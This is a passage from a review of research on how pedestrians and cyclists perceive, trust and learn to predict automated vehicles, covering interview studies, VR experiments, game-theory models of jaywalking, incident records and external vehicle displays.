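| Feeling unsafe, or less safe than around human drivers | 25 |
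| Never having had an unsafe encounter | 22 |
| Feeling safe, or safer than around human drivers | 20 |
| Not knowing whether the vehicle had detected them | 20 |
| Not knowing what the vehicle would do next | 18 |
| More frustration or anger | 17 |
| Lack of control | 12 |
| Stress, nervousness, fear, anxiety or surprise | 10 |
| Predictable behaviour | 10 |
| The vehicle keeping its speed and hitting or nearly hitting someone | 8 |
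| Sudden stops, after which the vehicle soon moved again | 7 |

These are counts of mentions, and people who didn't mention a subject may still have had an opinion about it. The questions also influenced the totals. One asked participants to think of an encounter when they had felt unsafe, which must have raised the number who described one. Another asked whether the vehicle had communicated that it had seen them, which invited them to say that they couldn't tell. No question asked about stress or fear, so the 10 people who mentioned such feelings did so with less prompting, and others may have had them without saying so.

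The interviews therefore show that comfort and unease are both common among people who know the vehicles well, but not that 48% of residents feel unsafe or that only 19% feel stressed. Some people felt both. One participant said that crossing in front of an automated vehicle was no longer a concern because "they stop and they're safe", but also described jogging across a side street when a turning car failed to slow down.

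Some of the worst stories involve cars with driver assistance rather than driverless vehicles. In one, a Tesla with driver assistance hit a participant's car on a freeway while the Tesla's driver was asleep. Twenty-eight people mentioned news of fatal accidents, which was also mostly about Tesla's system. Twelve participants had seen an attentive human operator on board an automated vehicle. Residents' opinions of "self-driving cars" draw on all of these, so a pedestrian may distrust a driverless robotaxi because of a crash in which a person was supposed to be driving.

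### Being unsure whether the car has seen you

The participants who doubted that a vehicle had detected them often described what they would have done if it had had a driver. One cyclist, faced with a robotaxi that didn't stop, said that with a human they could have made eye contact, yelled or rung their bell, but with the robotaxi "there's nothing I can do". A pedestrian found it strange to see a 2,000-pound machine approaching and realise that it was "determining how I will live".

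Nine participants reported making eye contact with the vehicle itself, and seven used gestures. One thought they had probably just been "programmed" to look for a human face. People who know the driver's seat is empty may keep up the habit because it takes no effort, or because they hope the sensors will respond.

Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a similar complaint from the early months of driverless service in San Francisco. "You can't make eye contact with it," said a man named Shaykin, who was left "just hoping for the best". The same report describes Robert Foster, who was riding behind a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, when it drifted into a bike lane in Austin. He stayed at the intersection to see whether other Cruise cars would do the same, and within minutes two turned left into the same lane. Because cars in a fleet share their software,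 Foster had learned something about how all of them behave and where to avoid riding. He could have learned little about other drivers from one human driver's mistake.

That consistency also reassured 20 of the participants in the 52 interviews, who called the vehicles reliable. One said that an approaching car would slow down because "it always slows down the same way".

### What the correlations can show

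Nordhoff and colleagues also looked for themes that tended to occur together. Participants who described the vehicles as unpredictable were more likely to mention distrust, caution, stress and frustration. Those who mentioned stress were more likely to have described sudden stops, and those who felt unsafe were more likely to keep their distance. Mentions of frustration also tended to occur with mentions of vehicles getting stuck.

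Each theme is scored 1 if a participant mentioned it and 0 if not. For scores like these, the correlation the researchers used is the same as the coefficient

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of people who mentioned both themes, b and c are the numbers who mentioned only one or only the other, and d is the number who mentioned neither. The measure is zero when people were equally likely to mention one theme whether or not they mentioned the other.

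A reported link between two uncommon themes can depend on what one person said. Seven people mentioned sudden stops and ten mentioned stress. If the two were unrelated, one or two people would be expected to mention both. If, hypothetically, four people did, the correlation (φ) would be about 0.38, which is statistically significant by the usual test. With three people it would be 0.24, which is not.

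There were also about 80 themes, which form more than 3,000 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, roughly 150 pairs would appear linked by chance alone, and the article describes no correction for this. People who speak at length also mention more themes of every kind, which makes unrelated themes seem linked.

Even if the link between sudden stops and stress is real, its direction is unclear. Sudden stops may make people nervous, but nervous people may also notice and remember more of them. Participants who were familiar with the vehicles reported more sudden stops but also considered the vehicles more reliable, perhaps because they had seen more of everything the vehicles do. The link fits the idea that unexplained movements are stressful, which is a reason to run the experiment, since that would provide stronger evidence.

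### Respectful, self-centred or robotic

People describe automated vehicles as if they had a character. In the interviews, 32 participants called the driving cautious, hesitant, defensive or law-abiding. 23 found it humanlike or natural and 11 found it unnatural, with some people giving more than one description. One participant called the vehicle "a very respectful road user". Another found it "very self-centered" because it kept to its own speed regardless of the traffic around it and didn't respond to honking.

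The two may have been describing much the same driving from different positions, since a car's caution benefits a pedestrian in front of it but delays a driver behind it. One participant, who habitually drove 5 miles per hour over the limit, was annoyed at being stuck behind a car that sometimes drove below it. Another felt safe crossing in front of the vehicles because they had ridden in them so often, but was frustrated as a passenger when one stopped, started and jolted while trying to merge at rush hour.

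Some people on foot or on bicycles disliked the caution too, so position can't explain everything. Their reactions seem to have depended on whether they could see a reason for it. One participant said the vehicles' slowness made them "so predictable". Another considered them a giant unknown because they slowed down and stopped where a human driver wouldn't. A car that slows in the middle of an empty block is harder to predict than one that always slows for people at a crosswalk, although the software may apply the same caution in both places.

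Hesitation can also look like aggression up close. A cyclist complained of a vehicle that "kept slowly going" instead of stopping, and did not want a car moving into them even at low speed. The car may have been moving slowly as a precaution, but a driver who creeps towards a cyclist is usually trying to go first. Another cyclist thought it odd when an automated vehicle stopped about 2 feet away at a red light. Drivers usually leave about 5 feet as a courtesy, though no rule requires it.

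The missing driver also affects how angry people get. Ten participants described less frustration or road rage, and 17 described more. "There's nothing there to be angry at," one explained, and another had stopped giving drivers the finger. The motorist behind the two stalled Waymos was angrier because there was no one to shout at. Perhaps people let go of a brief annoyance when they cannot blame anyone for it, but become angrier when they need someone to move the car. Some of those who see the vehicles' caution as weakness cut in front of them.

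The journal received the interview study in April 2024, so all of these descriptions concern older software. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described much pushier driving. At a four-way stop in San Francisco, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A photo caption described the cars as "getting impatient with pedestrians". One regular passenger had until recently avoided taking them downtown because they weren't agile enough. These few scenes can't show how the whole fleet drives, but they match SFist's account of cars that roll forward before a pedestrian has finished crossing.

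Even the older cars did not always give way. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarises an article by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk on his street. He would step onto the crosswalk, look at the car and wait. His recordings come from one crosswalk and can't establish how often the cars fail to stop, but they refute the interviewee who said of the cars, "I know they are going to stop for sure".

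### The WEpods shuttles in Gelderland

Dutch residents were living alongside slower automated vehicles several years earlier. The WEpods, small shuttles in the province of Gelderland, had a top speed of 15 km/h and carried a steward. *Safety of Pedestrians and Cyclists when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Rodríguez Cabezas, 2017) describes them as the first automated pods to run on public roads amid other traffic for an extended period. The study used 22 face-to-face interviews, a focus group of 8 people and an online survey of 198, and focused on junctions without traffic lights.

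Overall, pedestrians and cyclists said they felt significantly safer around the shuttles than around ordinary motor vehicles. This comparison is not a fair test of automation, because the ordinary vehicles could travel at up to 30 km/h. At twice the speed, a vehicle of the same weight has four times the energy in a collision. People might have felt just as safe around a human driver doing 15 km/h, and the study gives low speed as one likely reason for their trust.

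The advantage disappeared at junctions without signals, where cyclists felt less safe with the shuttles than with ordinary vehicles, while pedestrians' feelings did not differ significantly. Pedestrians, but not cyclists, said more often that they would use a dedicated crossing when a shuttle was around. This may be a sign of unease that did not show in pedestrians' safety ratings.

Cyclists most need to know what a shuttle will do at junctions without signals. They approach faster than pedestrians, so they have less time to watch the shuttle slow down, and if they stop unnecessarily they have to put a foot down and start again. They also had reason to doubt that a shuttle would yield. De Ceunynck and colleagues later filmed turning shuttles in Oslo that failed to yield to many of the cyclists riding straight on. The Dutch study did not test why cyclists felt less safe, and its respondents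 compared their own impressions rather than timed encounters.

Other results show that these impressions can be poorly informed. About 81% of respondents trusted the technology, and many expected a shuttle to stop in every situation, even for people breaking the traffic rules. Yet 63% did not know there was a steward on board. Those who did know felt safer, as did those who had already encountered a shuttle. Respondents who said they relied on drivers' eye contact and gestures were more likely to prefer a dedicated crossing when a shuttle was near, perhaps because they missed having those cues.

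People were generally confident around both the shuttles and the robotaxis but had specific doubts. The Frisc reports that 60% of respondents to a University of California, Berkeley survey in San Francisco felt safe around driverless cars. A resident who gave that answer could still feel uneasy at one awkward corner.

### Close calls and collisions in 2026

The CNN investigation published in June 2026 drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos from social media. According to Maxwell's summary, the investigation documented hundreds of incidents, including cars that allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians. Many of the complaints came from San Francisco, where residents reported close calls involving cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. A cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered when she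 collided with its cars, which were blocking a bike lane.

Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that the vast majority of trips were uneventful. Several hundred recorded incidents would indeed be a tiny fraction of that many rides, but the count leaves out close calls that nobody reported, and few people file a complaint because a car startled them. NBC Bay Area found that companies can legally keep near misses secret, and Waymo declined to tell the broadcaster how often they happen. A proposal in Arizona to make companies report them to regulators failed to advance.

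NBC Bay Area reviewed a year of complaints to California's Department of Motor Vehicles from when Cruise still ran robotaxis. Roughly 30% of the more than 200 complaints described safety concerns in crosswalks. About a fifth of those, or around a dozen, involved Waymo, and most of the others involved Cruise. Comparing how often each company's cars frightened people would require knowing how many miles each company drove.

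Video is stronger evidence than a complaint because it shows how the vehicle moved. The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* describes a video in which a Cruise car accelerates towards two women and two children in a crosswalk, brakes briefly, and then swerves around them. By contrast, Maxwell's report on the August 2026 incident in Noe Valley gives a father's account and the company's denial, which disagree about what would have happened if events had gone slightly differently.

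Official records are more reliable about collisions, but their headings leave out important details. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo filed with NHTSA about a cyclist seriously injured in Miami Beach in July 2026. A list of crashes would show only that a Waymo and a bicycle were involved and that someone went to hospital. According to the report's narrative, the robotaxi was driving slowly because of a pedestrian and stopped when a passenger car pulled out from the opposite kerb. That car then began a U-turn and hit the cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of the stationary Waymo.

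The company wrote the narrative and does not say whether the other driver took the robotaxi's stop as an invitation to turn. If so, the case would be relevant to predictability, which a crash count would not show.

Federal regulators have investigated some of the situations that parents fear most. One investigation followed a Waymo robotaxi striking a child outside an elementary school (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). In 2025, NHTSA opened another into how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses. It knew of one incident, but the cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. An investigation is not a finding of fault, and *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) describes a crash record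 that is improving, with caveats.

### Evidence of distress

None of these records measures how an encounter affected the person involved. A crash report can show that a cyclist went to hospital, a video that a family jumped back, and a complaint that someone was upset enough to write. Regulators' files and companies' replies are not designed to record whether any of them slept badly, changed their route or stopped cycling. The cyclist's lawsuit, as Maxwell summarises it, is about physical injuries.

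The most dramatic psychological language comes from a passenger's story. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026) reports that Elliot Slade's robotaxi drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up, and that a highway patrol officer chased it. A headline on the story uses the term "PTSD". Slade's fear is easy to believe, but the headline doesn't establish a diagnosis, which would require symptoms lasting more than a month. Being trapped inside an out-of-control car is also different from standing at a kerb in front of one.

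The 52 interviews provide the closest evidence of lasting effects on people outside the vehicle, because participants described their habits as well as individual encounters. Nineteen had become more cautious around automated vehicles, 17 let them go first and 15 kept a greater distance. These may be sensible adjustments that delay people by a few seconds. Avoidance would be more worrying. Some participants did change direction to avoid the vehicles, but the study combines them with people who criticised the technology on social media or protested against it in a single group of 14, so the number who changed their routes is unknown.

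The interviews also contain signs of the reverse. Twenty-four participants said they were familiar with the vehicles from seeing them every day. One who was starting to get used to them said, "At first, it was a little unsettling."

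## What people learn from repeated encounters

As people get used to robotaxis, their behaviour can change in several ways, not necessarily at the same time. They may predict the cars better, for example by learning how a robotaxi slows down when it is going to yield. They may feel calmer when one approaches, or look at it less. They may also learn that it gives way and start to take advantage of that. Any of these changes could make someone step off the kerb sooner, so a researcher who records only when people step off cannot tell which has happened. Better prediction generally makes crossing safer, but feeling calmer, looking less and taking advantage of the car are safe only if people predict its behaviour correctly.

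Psychologists often describe the effect of practice with a power law:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(n) is how long a person takes on the nth attempt, and b describes how fast they improve. People improve most at the start. Yang (2024), in *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, notes a dispute about fitting this curve to averages. If each person improves suddenly but at a different moment, the average time still falls smoothly, as if everyone had learned gradually.

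### The second session in Coventry

In a virtual-reality experiment from Coventry, published in April 2026, 30 people encountered automated cars and lorries in repeated sessions. In the second session, they started crossing 31% earlier than in the first, spent 59% less time looking at the vehicle, and had 56% fewer skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal.

Participants may have learned what they needed to know about the vehicles and stopped spending effort on the rest. They may also have become complacent. Whether it is worth looking at a car again depends on the chance q that it will do something unexpected, the harm L that this would cause, and the effort c of looking. Another look is worthwhile if

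q × L > c

People can reasonably look less once they have correctly learned that q is small. They are complacent if q is as large as ever and they look less because nothing has gone wrong yet, though their eye movements could be identical in both cases.

Earlier crossings and fewer looks at the vehicle do not by themselves show that people had learned about it. In the same experiment, participants under time pressure decided about 47% faster, walked 30% quicker and looked at the vehicle 91% less than those who were not, although hurrying had taught them nothing about the vehicle. The drop in arousal is not conclusive either, because by the second session people had also got used to the headset, the sensors and the task.

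To distinguish learning from complacency, researchers would have to change the vehicle's behaviour after participants had practised with it, then compare their responses with those of newcomers. If practised participants noticed the change as quickly as newcomers, they had probably been ignoring only what was safe to ignore. The Leeds experiment with the misleading light came close to this design, but it did not test newcomers with the same failure.

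Two sessions also cannot show where the change levels off. People probably would not keep improving as fast as the power law predicts, because everyone needs some time to look and decide. If the 31% followed that law, with each session counting as one attempt, people would start crossing 44% earlier in a third session than in the first, and 71% earlier in a tenth. Yang describes a Wizard-of-Oz study by Joisten and colleagues, with three sessions over five days, in which people felt safer after the first day but not reliably safer on the third day than on the second. In a video study by Faas and colleagues, trust rose and people started crossing sooner over three sessions held seven to nine days apart, so some of the learning seems to last at least a week.

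### Repeated crossings in Leeds

In her thesis, Yang studied changes within a single visit. In one experiment, she connected a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that 32 pairs of people could meet on the same virtual road. Each pedestrian met the same driver 40 times, with the car arriving 3 to 7 seconds after the pedestrian stepped into view. Every combination of time gap and crossing type came up four times. Both people had to imagine that they were late for an important meeting.

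Pedestrians became more willing to cross over repeated encounters, mainly when the car was only 3 or 4 seconds away. The drivers did not brake harder or further away in later encounters, so more cautious driving does not explain this. But the evidence is fragile, because repetition had no detectable effect (p = 0.768) in Yang's simpler statistical model, which included only the type of crossing, the time gap and the number of encounters. The effect appeared only after she added the drivers' behaviour and several interactions between the variables.

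Human drivers were at the wheel in this experiment, and the pedestrians knew it, though the thesis's final chapter treats the result as adaptation to automated vehicles with a consistent driving style. The experiment may show how people learn one driver's habits, which is a fair model of a fleet whose cars all run the same software. But it cannot show that people learn about software in the same way.

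Another of Yang's experiments did include automated vehicles, at a virtual crossroads. When they yielded, they slowed down, edged forward and only then stopped, which pedestrians could easily misread. With practice, people turned their heads less often before crossing. This drop was visible after a single exposure when the vehicle had a light signal, but came more gradually when it didn't. People can therefore get used to an odd manoeuvre if they see it often enough and it always ends the same way.

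Fewer head turns may mean that people are less uncertain or less careful. The timing of the remaining head turns would help show which, because people in the same experiment turned their heads most about a second before they set off, as pedestrians on real streets do. Someone who skips the earlier glances but keeps this last check can still notice that a car has failed to stop.

### How trial order can imitate learning

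Some apparent learning comes from the order in which researchers present trials. In *Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies* (2026), Alam and Bazilinskyy compare two runs of a headset experiment with 40 trials. Fifty people each did the trials in a different random order, and another 50 all did them in the same order. Participants stood at a virtual kerb and squeezed a trigger whenever it felt unsafe to start crossing. After each trial, they rated from 0 to 100 how well they understood what the vehicle intended.

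On average, the order made almost no difference, and both groups marked 34% of the time as unsafe. But Alam and Bazilinskyy found that ratings of understanding rose more steeply during the session in the fixed-order group, by about a third of a point per trial, or some 13 points over the whole session. A researcher who had tested only that group might have reported that people were learning to read the vehicle.

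The fixed order put more yielding cars early on and more cars with a lit display later. This imbalance can make people seem to grow more afraid even if their reactions to each kind of car never change. As an invented example, suppose people feel unsafe 20% of the time when a car yields and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If 14 of the first 20 cars yield but only 6 of the last 20 do, which is about as uneven as the real sequence, the average rises from 29% in the first half to 41% in the second.

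When Alam and Bazilinskyy replaced trial number with the number of relevant trials each person had already seen, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically reliable. This suggests that the order of trials caused the difference, but it does not rule out learning. The two groups also consisted of different people tested at different times. Another fixed order might have distorted the results more, less or in the opposite direction.

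Shuffling the trials for each participant removes this problem, and Yang did so in her experiment with pairs. Shuffling does not remove the effect of getting used to the equipment, because that effect grows with every trial, whatever the order. To account for it, some participants would need to spend the first session in the same headset with ordinary traffic and meet automated vehicles only in the second.

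### The incentive to exploit a cautious car

Pedestrians may also learn that a robotaxi will stop if they simply walk out. Millard-Ball's prediction that people will take advantage of the cars' caution comes from game theory. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, set out the reasoning with invented payoffs, in which going first is worth 1, giving way costs 1 and a crash costs far more. If C is the cost of a crash, the possible outcomes are:

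| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian walks** | Pedestrian +1, vehicle −1 | Both −C |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Both −1 | Pedestrian −1, vehicle +1 |

This is the game of chicken, in which each side would like the other to give way but both dread a crash. Waiting costs the pedestrian 1 whatever the vehicle does. If the vehicle yields with probability p, walking is worth p − (1 − p)C on average. Walking is therefore better when p − (1 − p)C > −1, which rearranges to

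1 − p < 2/(C + 1)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a wait, a pedestrian should cross only if the chance that the vehicle fails to yield is below about 1 in 500. Şahin and colleagues give the same threshold as a 99.8% probability of yielding. If a crash is a million times as bad as a wait, the chance of failing to yield has to be below about 1 in 500,000.

Pedestrians can seldom be certain that a human driver will yield. The driver may be looking at a phone or refuse to give way, so pedestrians usually wait. They have no such reason to wait for an automated vehicle that is certain to yield, and on a busy street that vehicle might hardly move.

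The argument that pedestrians will exploit automated vehicles assumes they are very sure the vehicles will yield, and their own experience can't easily make them so. A vehicle that failed to yield once in 500 times would still have about a 5% chance of yielding 1,500 times in a row. Someone who stepped out in front of two robotaxis a day would need about two years to reach 1,500 encounters. People who exploit the cars sooner must be relying on what they have heard about the software, on other people's experience or on a low estimate of the harm. Even braking hard at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop, so no software could stop it in time for a person who steps out 10 metres ahead.

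The simple payoffs also leave out rules and other people's disapproval. If walking out brings an expected penalty F, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting it, the condition becomes

1 − p < (2 − F)/(C + 1)

Once F exceeds 2, the whole benefit of going first instead of waiting, exploiting even a perfectly obedient vehicle is not worthwhile.

Şahin and colleagues tested these ideas on 36 people who delivered pizzas in a virtual city and earned a little money for crossing. Participants jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, largely because the risk of a crash was lower and not because software was driving. Traffic rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both. The experiment supports the idea that lower risk encourages jaywalking, but a virtual crash has little consequence for the player, so the experiment cannot show how many people would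 take the same risk on a real street.

### Walking into a stream of cars

Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), in *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, used a virtual street to test the game of chicken over repeated attempts. Eighteen people had to cross through an endless stream of automated cars travelling at 50 km/h, at most 40 metres apart. Every car signalled that it would not yield, but braked and flashed red if someone stepped out anyway. The researchers had told participants that the cars had emergency brakes but that whether a car stopped was random.

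Each person faced the stream of cars three times, and in all 54 runs a car had to make an emergency stop. Average time on the pavement fell from 25.1 seconds in the first run to 17.9 in the third. Trust rose from 3.28 to 3.67 out of 5, and mental workload fell. Ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not change. Participants seem to have learned that the cars would stop if they walked out, but did not feel they understood the cars any better.

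Trust rose even though there were four collisions. At a rate of four in 54, walking out makes sense under the payoffs above only if a crash is less than about 26 times as bad as a wait. That may be true in a headset but not on a street. When asked what they would do in reality, 11 of the 18 participants said they would wait, one of them saying "it's my life that's at stake", and five said they would cross in front of the cars.

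People may have waited less because the stream of cars never ended and they learned that waiting was pointless in this simulation, rather than because they grew more willing to bully cars. The stream also always came last in the session, after six other trials. Because no one faced a stream of human-driven cars, Colley and colleagues cannot show that automation made people bolder.

### The driverless pods in Greenwich

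A 2018 trial in London tested the prediction with real vehicles. Four electric pods carried passengers through a space on the Greenwich Peninsula that only pedestrians and cyclists had used before. Each pod had the word "driverless" on its body, carried a steward and travelled at about 15 km/h. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (2022), Hulse tests both parts of Millard-Ball's argument: that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around automated vehicles, and that they will therefore take more risks.

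Before the trial began, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated how likely various road users were to be hurt. They thought pedestrians would be in about as much danger among automated vehicles as among ordinary ones, but that passengers would be more at risk in an automated vehicle. *Wait or cross?* tabulates a survey in which Australians were more optimistic about pedestrians.

Over five weeks, Hulse's team then watched 66 pedestrians in Greenwich cross the pods' path where a side road met the shared space. Just over half let the pod go first, either by waiting for it to pass before they set off (11%) or by stepping out and then going round behind it (41%). The remaining 48% crossed in front. In earlier studies of ordinary motor vehicles, 35% to 40% of pedestrians had waited at unmarked crossing points. The lower figure in Greenwich looks like the boldness that Millard-Ball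 predicted, but it doesn't include the pedestrians who went behind the pod.

About half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was 10 metres away or less, which Hulse classes as objectively unsafe. But a pod travelling at 15 km/h and braking at a moderate 3 m/s² stops in about 3 metres, so people may have been responding sensibly to a slow vehicle, whether a person or software was driving it. Nobody observed human-driven vehicles at the same spot and speed, so the comparison with earlier studies can't separate the effects of the software, the speed and the shared space.

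Further along the route, the researchers recorded 264 encounters in which a pod and a pedestrian, jogger or cyclist passed each other. 95% of people moved aside when a pod approached head-on, and 73% did when it came from behind. Without pods around, more than half of people had walked or ridden in the middle or spread across the whole space. One young man deliberately stayed in front of a pod, forcing it to follow him slowly, then swore at it and let it through. Such behaviour was very rare, but stepping aside on an open path takes so little effort that it is a weak test of whether people would give up something they wanted.

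Hulse concludes that, contrary to the prediction, people did not take more risks around the pods. The survey and the passing encounters support this conclusion better than the crossings do. But Millard-Ball's argument depends on people being confident that the vehicles will yield, and they may not have had that confidence because the pods were new. Hulse warns that people might experiment as they gain experience, and that risky habits could form if the experiments succeed. Her team did not follow individuals over time, so the study describes how people in a neighbourhood first reacted to cautious vehicles, not what they would have learned after a few years with them.

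### When the car changes

What people learn is useful only while the vehicles keep behaving the same way. Suppose a software update reduces how often a robotaxi yields at a certain crossing from 99% to 90%. A pedestrian who crosses there every morning has about a 35% chance of seeing the first ten robotaxis after the update all yield, which would give her no sign of the change. If she has also learned to look less, she may not notice the change until a car is already too close. An update that made robotaxis yield more often would mostly waste her time, because she would wait for cars that were now going to stop.

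A second company can cause a similar problem as soon as it arrives. If one fleet yields to 98% of people at a crossing, another yields to 70%, and four in five robotaxis belong to the first, someone who can't tell them apart will come to expect both to yield about 92% of the time, and so will trust the second fleet far too much. Someone who can tell them apart still has only a quarter as many encounters with the second fleet to learn from as with the first.

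Rare failures are even harder to learn about, because they tend to happen in situations people don't encounter day to day. A commuter may know exactly how a robotaxi behaves at her usual crosswalk but not what it will do there during a power cut, or in the other unfamiliar situations that The Star describes. Yang warns that a sensor fault that suddenly changes a vehicle's behaviour could cause collisions with people who have adapted to how it usually behaves.

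Driving styles change. Waymo's cars in San Francisco, for example, became pushier in 2025. In game theory terms, a company might want this because pedestrians have more reason to wait when a car yields less predictably. Şahin and colleagues mention a proposal for vehicles to intrude slightly on a pedestrian's space, without a serious risk of a crash, so that pedestrians are less likely to exploit them.

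No published study appears to have measured how the pushier style affected pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's crash figures pool miles driven by many versions of the software, so they don't isolate the style's effect. The close calls that Maxwell summarises don't isolate it either, because the fleet was growing over the same period, and more robotaxis would have produced more incidents even if their driving had stayed the same. A researcher could film the same crosswalks before and after a known update and record how long people wait, how often they check the car and how often they step back. Filming how people respond to human-driven cars there in the same weeks would help rule out weather, season and changes in traffic as explanations.

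## Ways to make the vehicle easier to predict

People can learn how a car behaves only if its behavior follows a pattern and stays the same for long enough. Companies and public authorities can help in four main ways. Developers can program the car to move in ways that show people earlier what it is about to do. They can also add an external display that shows what the software has detected or plans to do. A label can show only that software is driving, so people have to infer the rest from what they know about such cars. Public education can give them that knowledge beforehand, but it can't cover what a particular car is doing during an encounter.

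### Clearer motion

Tian's participants in Leeds recognised more readily that a car was yielding when it braked early, and the cyclists in Harkin's video study felt safest when a turning car braked early. Developers can therefore use braking to signal that the car is yielding as well as to stop it. Steady braking also helps, because if the car eases off and brakes again, a pedestrian who had begun to trust that it was slowing has to reassess it.

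Exaggerated motion seems to backfire. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023) cites an experiment by Zimmermann and Wettach in which cars stopped or accelerated abruptly to make their next move obvious. Pedestrians reacted with negative emotions and had little confidence in the cars.

Early braking costs travel time, though not much per stop. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate d takes v/d seconds to stop. At full speed it would have covered the same distance in half that time, so braking loses

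v/(2d)

A car braking to a stop from 50 km/h loses 3.5 seconds at a gentle 2 m/s² and 1.7 seconds at 4 m/s². Braking gently adds 1.7 seconds per stop, or about 17 seconds on a trip with ten stops. The car may recover some of this time, because pedestrians who recognise early braking sometimes set off before it has stopped, which lets it leave sooner, but it recovers none if it slows for someone who was only standing at the kerb.

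A car that has stopped for a pedestrian makes its intention clearest by staying still until the person has crossed, because a slow roll looks like an attempt to go first. This delays the car. On a two-lane street 7 metres wide, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second leaves the nearer lane after 2.5 seconds and reaches the far kerb after 5, so a car in the nearer lane waits 2.5 seconds longer than if it had moved as soon as its own lane was clear.

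A ban on creeping would need exceptions. A car may have to edge out to see past a parked van, and a car that never moves while anyone stands at the kerb could wait indefinitely for someone who is looking at her phone and not trying to cross.

### Labels and public education

Most of the Delft cyclists wanted to be able to tell automated cars from ordinary ones, but there is little evidence that labels help. Labels made no clear difference in Hagenzieker's photo experiment. In Vlakveld's videos, a recognisably automated car made cyclists somewhat more cautious, which is useful only if the caution is warranted.

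A common label would also encourage people to expect the same behavior from every company's vehicles. Human drivers can read the label too, and some may exploit the vehicles' caution, as participants in Harkin's focus groups feared.

Education can correct specific mistakes, such as the belief that a car will always stop once it has detected someone. It could also teach people that a stationary robotaxi may be waiting for something other than them. But Vlakveld's films and Hagenzieker's written descriptions show that a slanted account can easily change people's confidence without telling them what a car will do.

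Some public information is meant to win approval for automated vehicles more than to help people understand them. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) mentions a report by DG Cities, which found that messages about the vehicles' safety features were more effective than messages about human error. A pedestrian who believes the cars are safe still doesn't know whether the one in front of her is about to move. Lessons about how the vehicles drive also go out of date when the software changes, and they don't reach tourists or small children.

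### Four kinds of display message

Displays can carry four kinds of message, and each leaves something out:

| Message | Example | What a pedestrian still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| State | "Braking", or a lamp showing that software is driving | Whether the car will stop, and for whom |
| Detection | A light on the side of the car nearest to her | Whether the car will let her go first |
| Intention | A pulsing band that means the car will yield | Whether the message is for her, and whether the plan will hold |
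| Instruction | "Walk" | Whether every other vehicle will stop too |

Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022) compared some of these outdoors in *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*. A car with a hidden driver approached at 20 km/h and either drove past or began to slow 22 metres away. Participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross. For seven of the 17 people in the analysis, a light on the roof showed only that the car was driving itself. For the other ten, the part of the light nearest to them also came on when the car "detected" them, and pulsed if the car was going to yield.

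When the car yielded, the plain-light group felt safe for 79% to 87% of the measured approach, depending on the session, and the group with fuller messages for 81% to 84%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.96). By the third session, people with the fuller messages felt safe in every trial once the yielding car was within 10 metres, while the plain-light group's sense of safety still dipped at about 5 metres. This pattern is plausible, because a car at walking pace gives people little motion to read. But the evidence for it comes from graphs of small groups, and the statistical test did not examine close range separately.

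Over the study's three sessions, feelings of safety rose reliably only in front of the ordinary car. The rise for the automated car could have been due to chance (p = 0.087), which qualifies what Yang reported about the sessions.

In larger surveys, people say they would hesitate less with a display. Bonneviot and her co-authors showed 731 people in France short videos of an automated vehicle with each of three communication systems, and asked them to imagine crossing in front of it. The first system used bands of lights with symbols on the vehicle, the second used a talking cartoon driver on the windscreen, and the third used a row of connected poles along the road with traffic lights and speakers.

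On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents' uncertainty averaged 4.43 without any system, 3.79 with the light bands, 3.52 with the cartoon driver and 3.51 with the poles. These drops of about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations are moderate. However, everyone rated the plain vehicle first and knew that the survey was evaluating systems meant to help pedestrians, and both bias the results in the systems' favour.

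Respondents also saw a dangerous case in which a second car overtook the stopped one and each system flashed a warning. They rated how much they agreed that the warning would make them want to cross, and the three averages ranged from 3.35 to 3.49, just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Bonneviot and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that people would on average cross despite the warning. But a warning against crossing should have produced answers near 1, so many respondents either misunderstood the question or took any display as reassurance.

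### One light for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most display experiments involve one pedestrian and one car. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people aged 21 to 30 each do three tasks in virtual reality: cross a street on foot, drive to a junction using a steering wheel and pedals, and ride a stationary bicycle past cars turning right across their path. In half the scenes, a cyan band on all four sides of the automated car blinked when the car was yielding. Some scenes also included bystanders, or other road users who cut across the participant's path.

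The table combines the three roles. An effect size of 0 means no difference, and 1 is the largest possible.

| Rating | Without display | With display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
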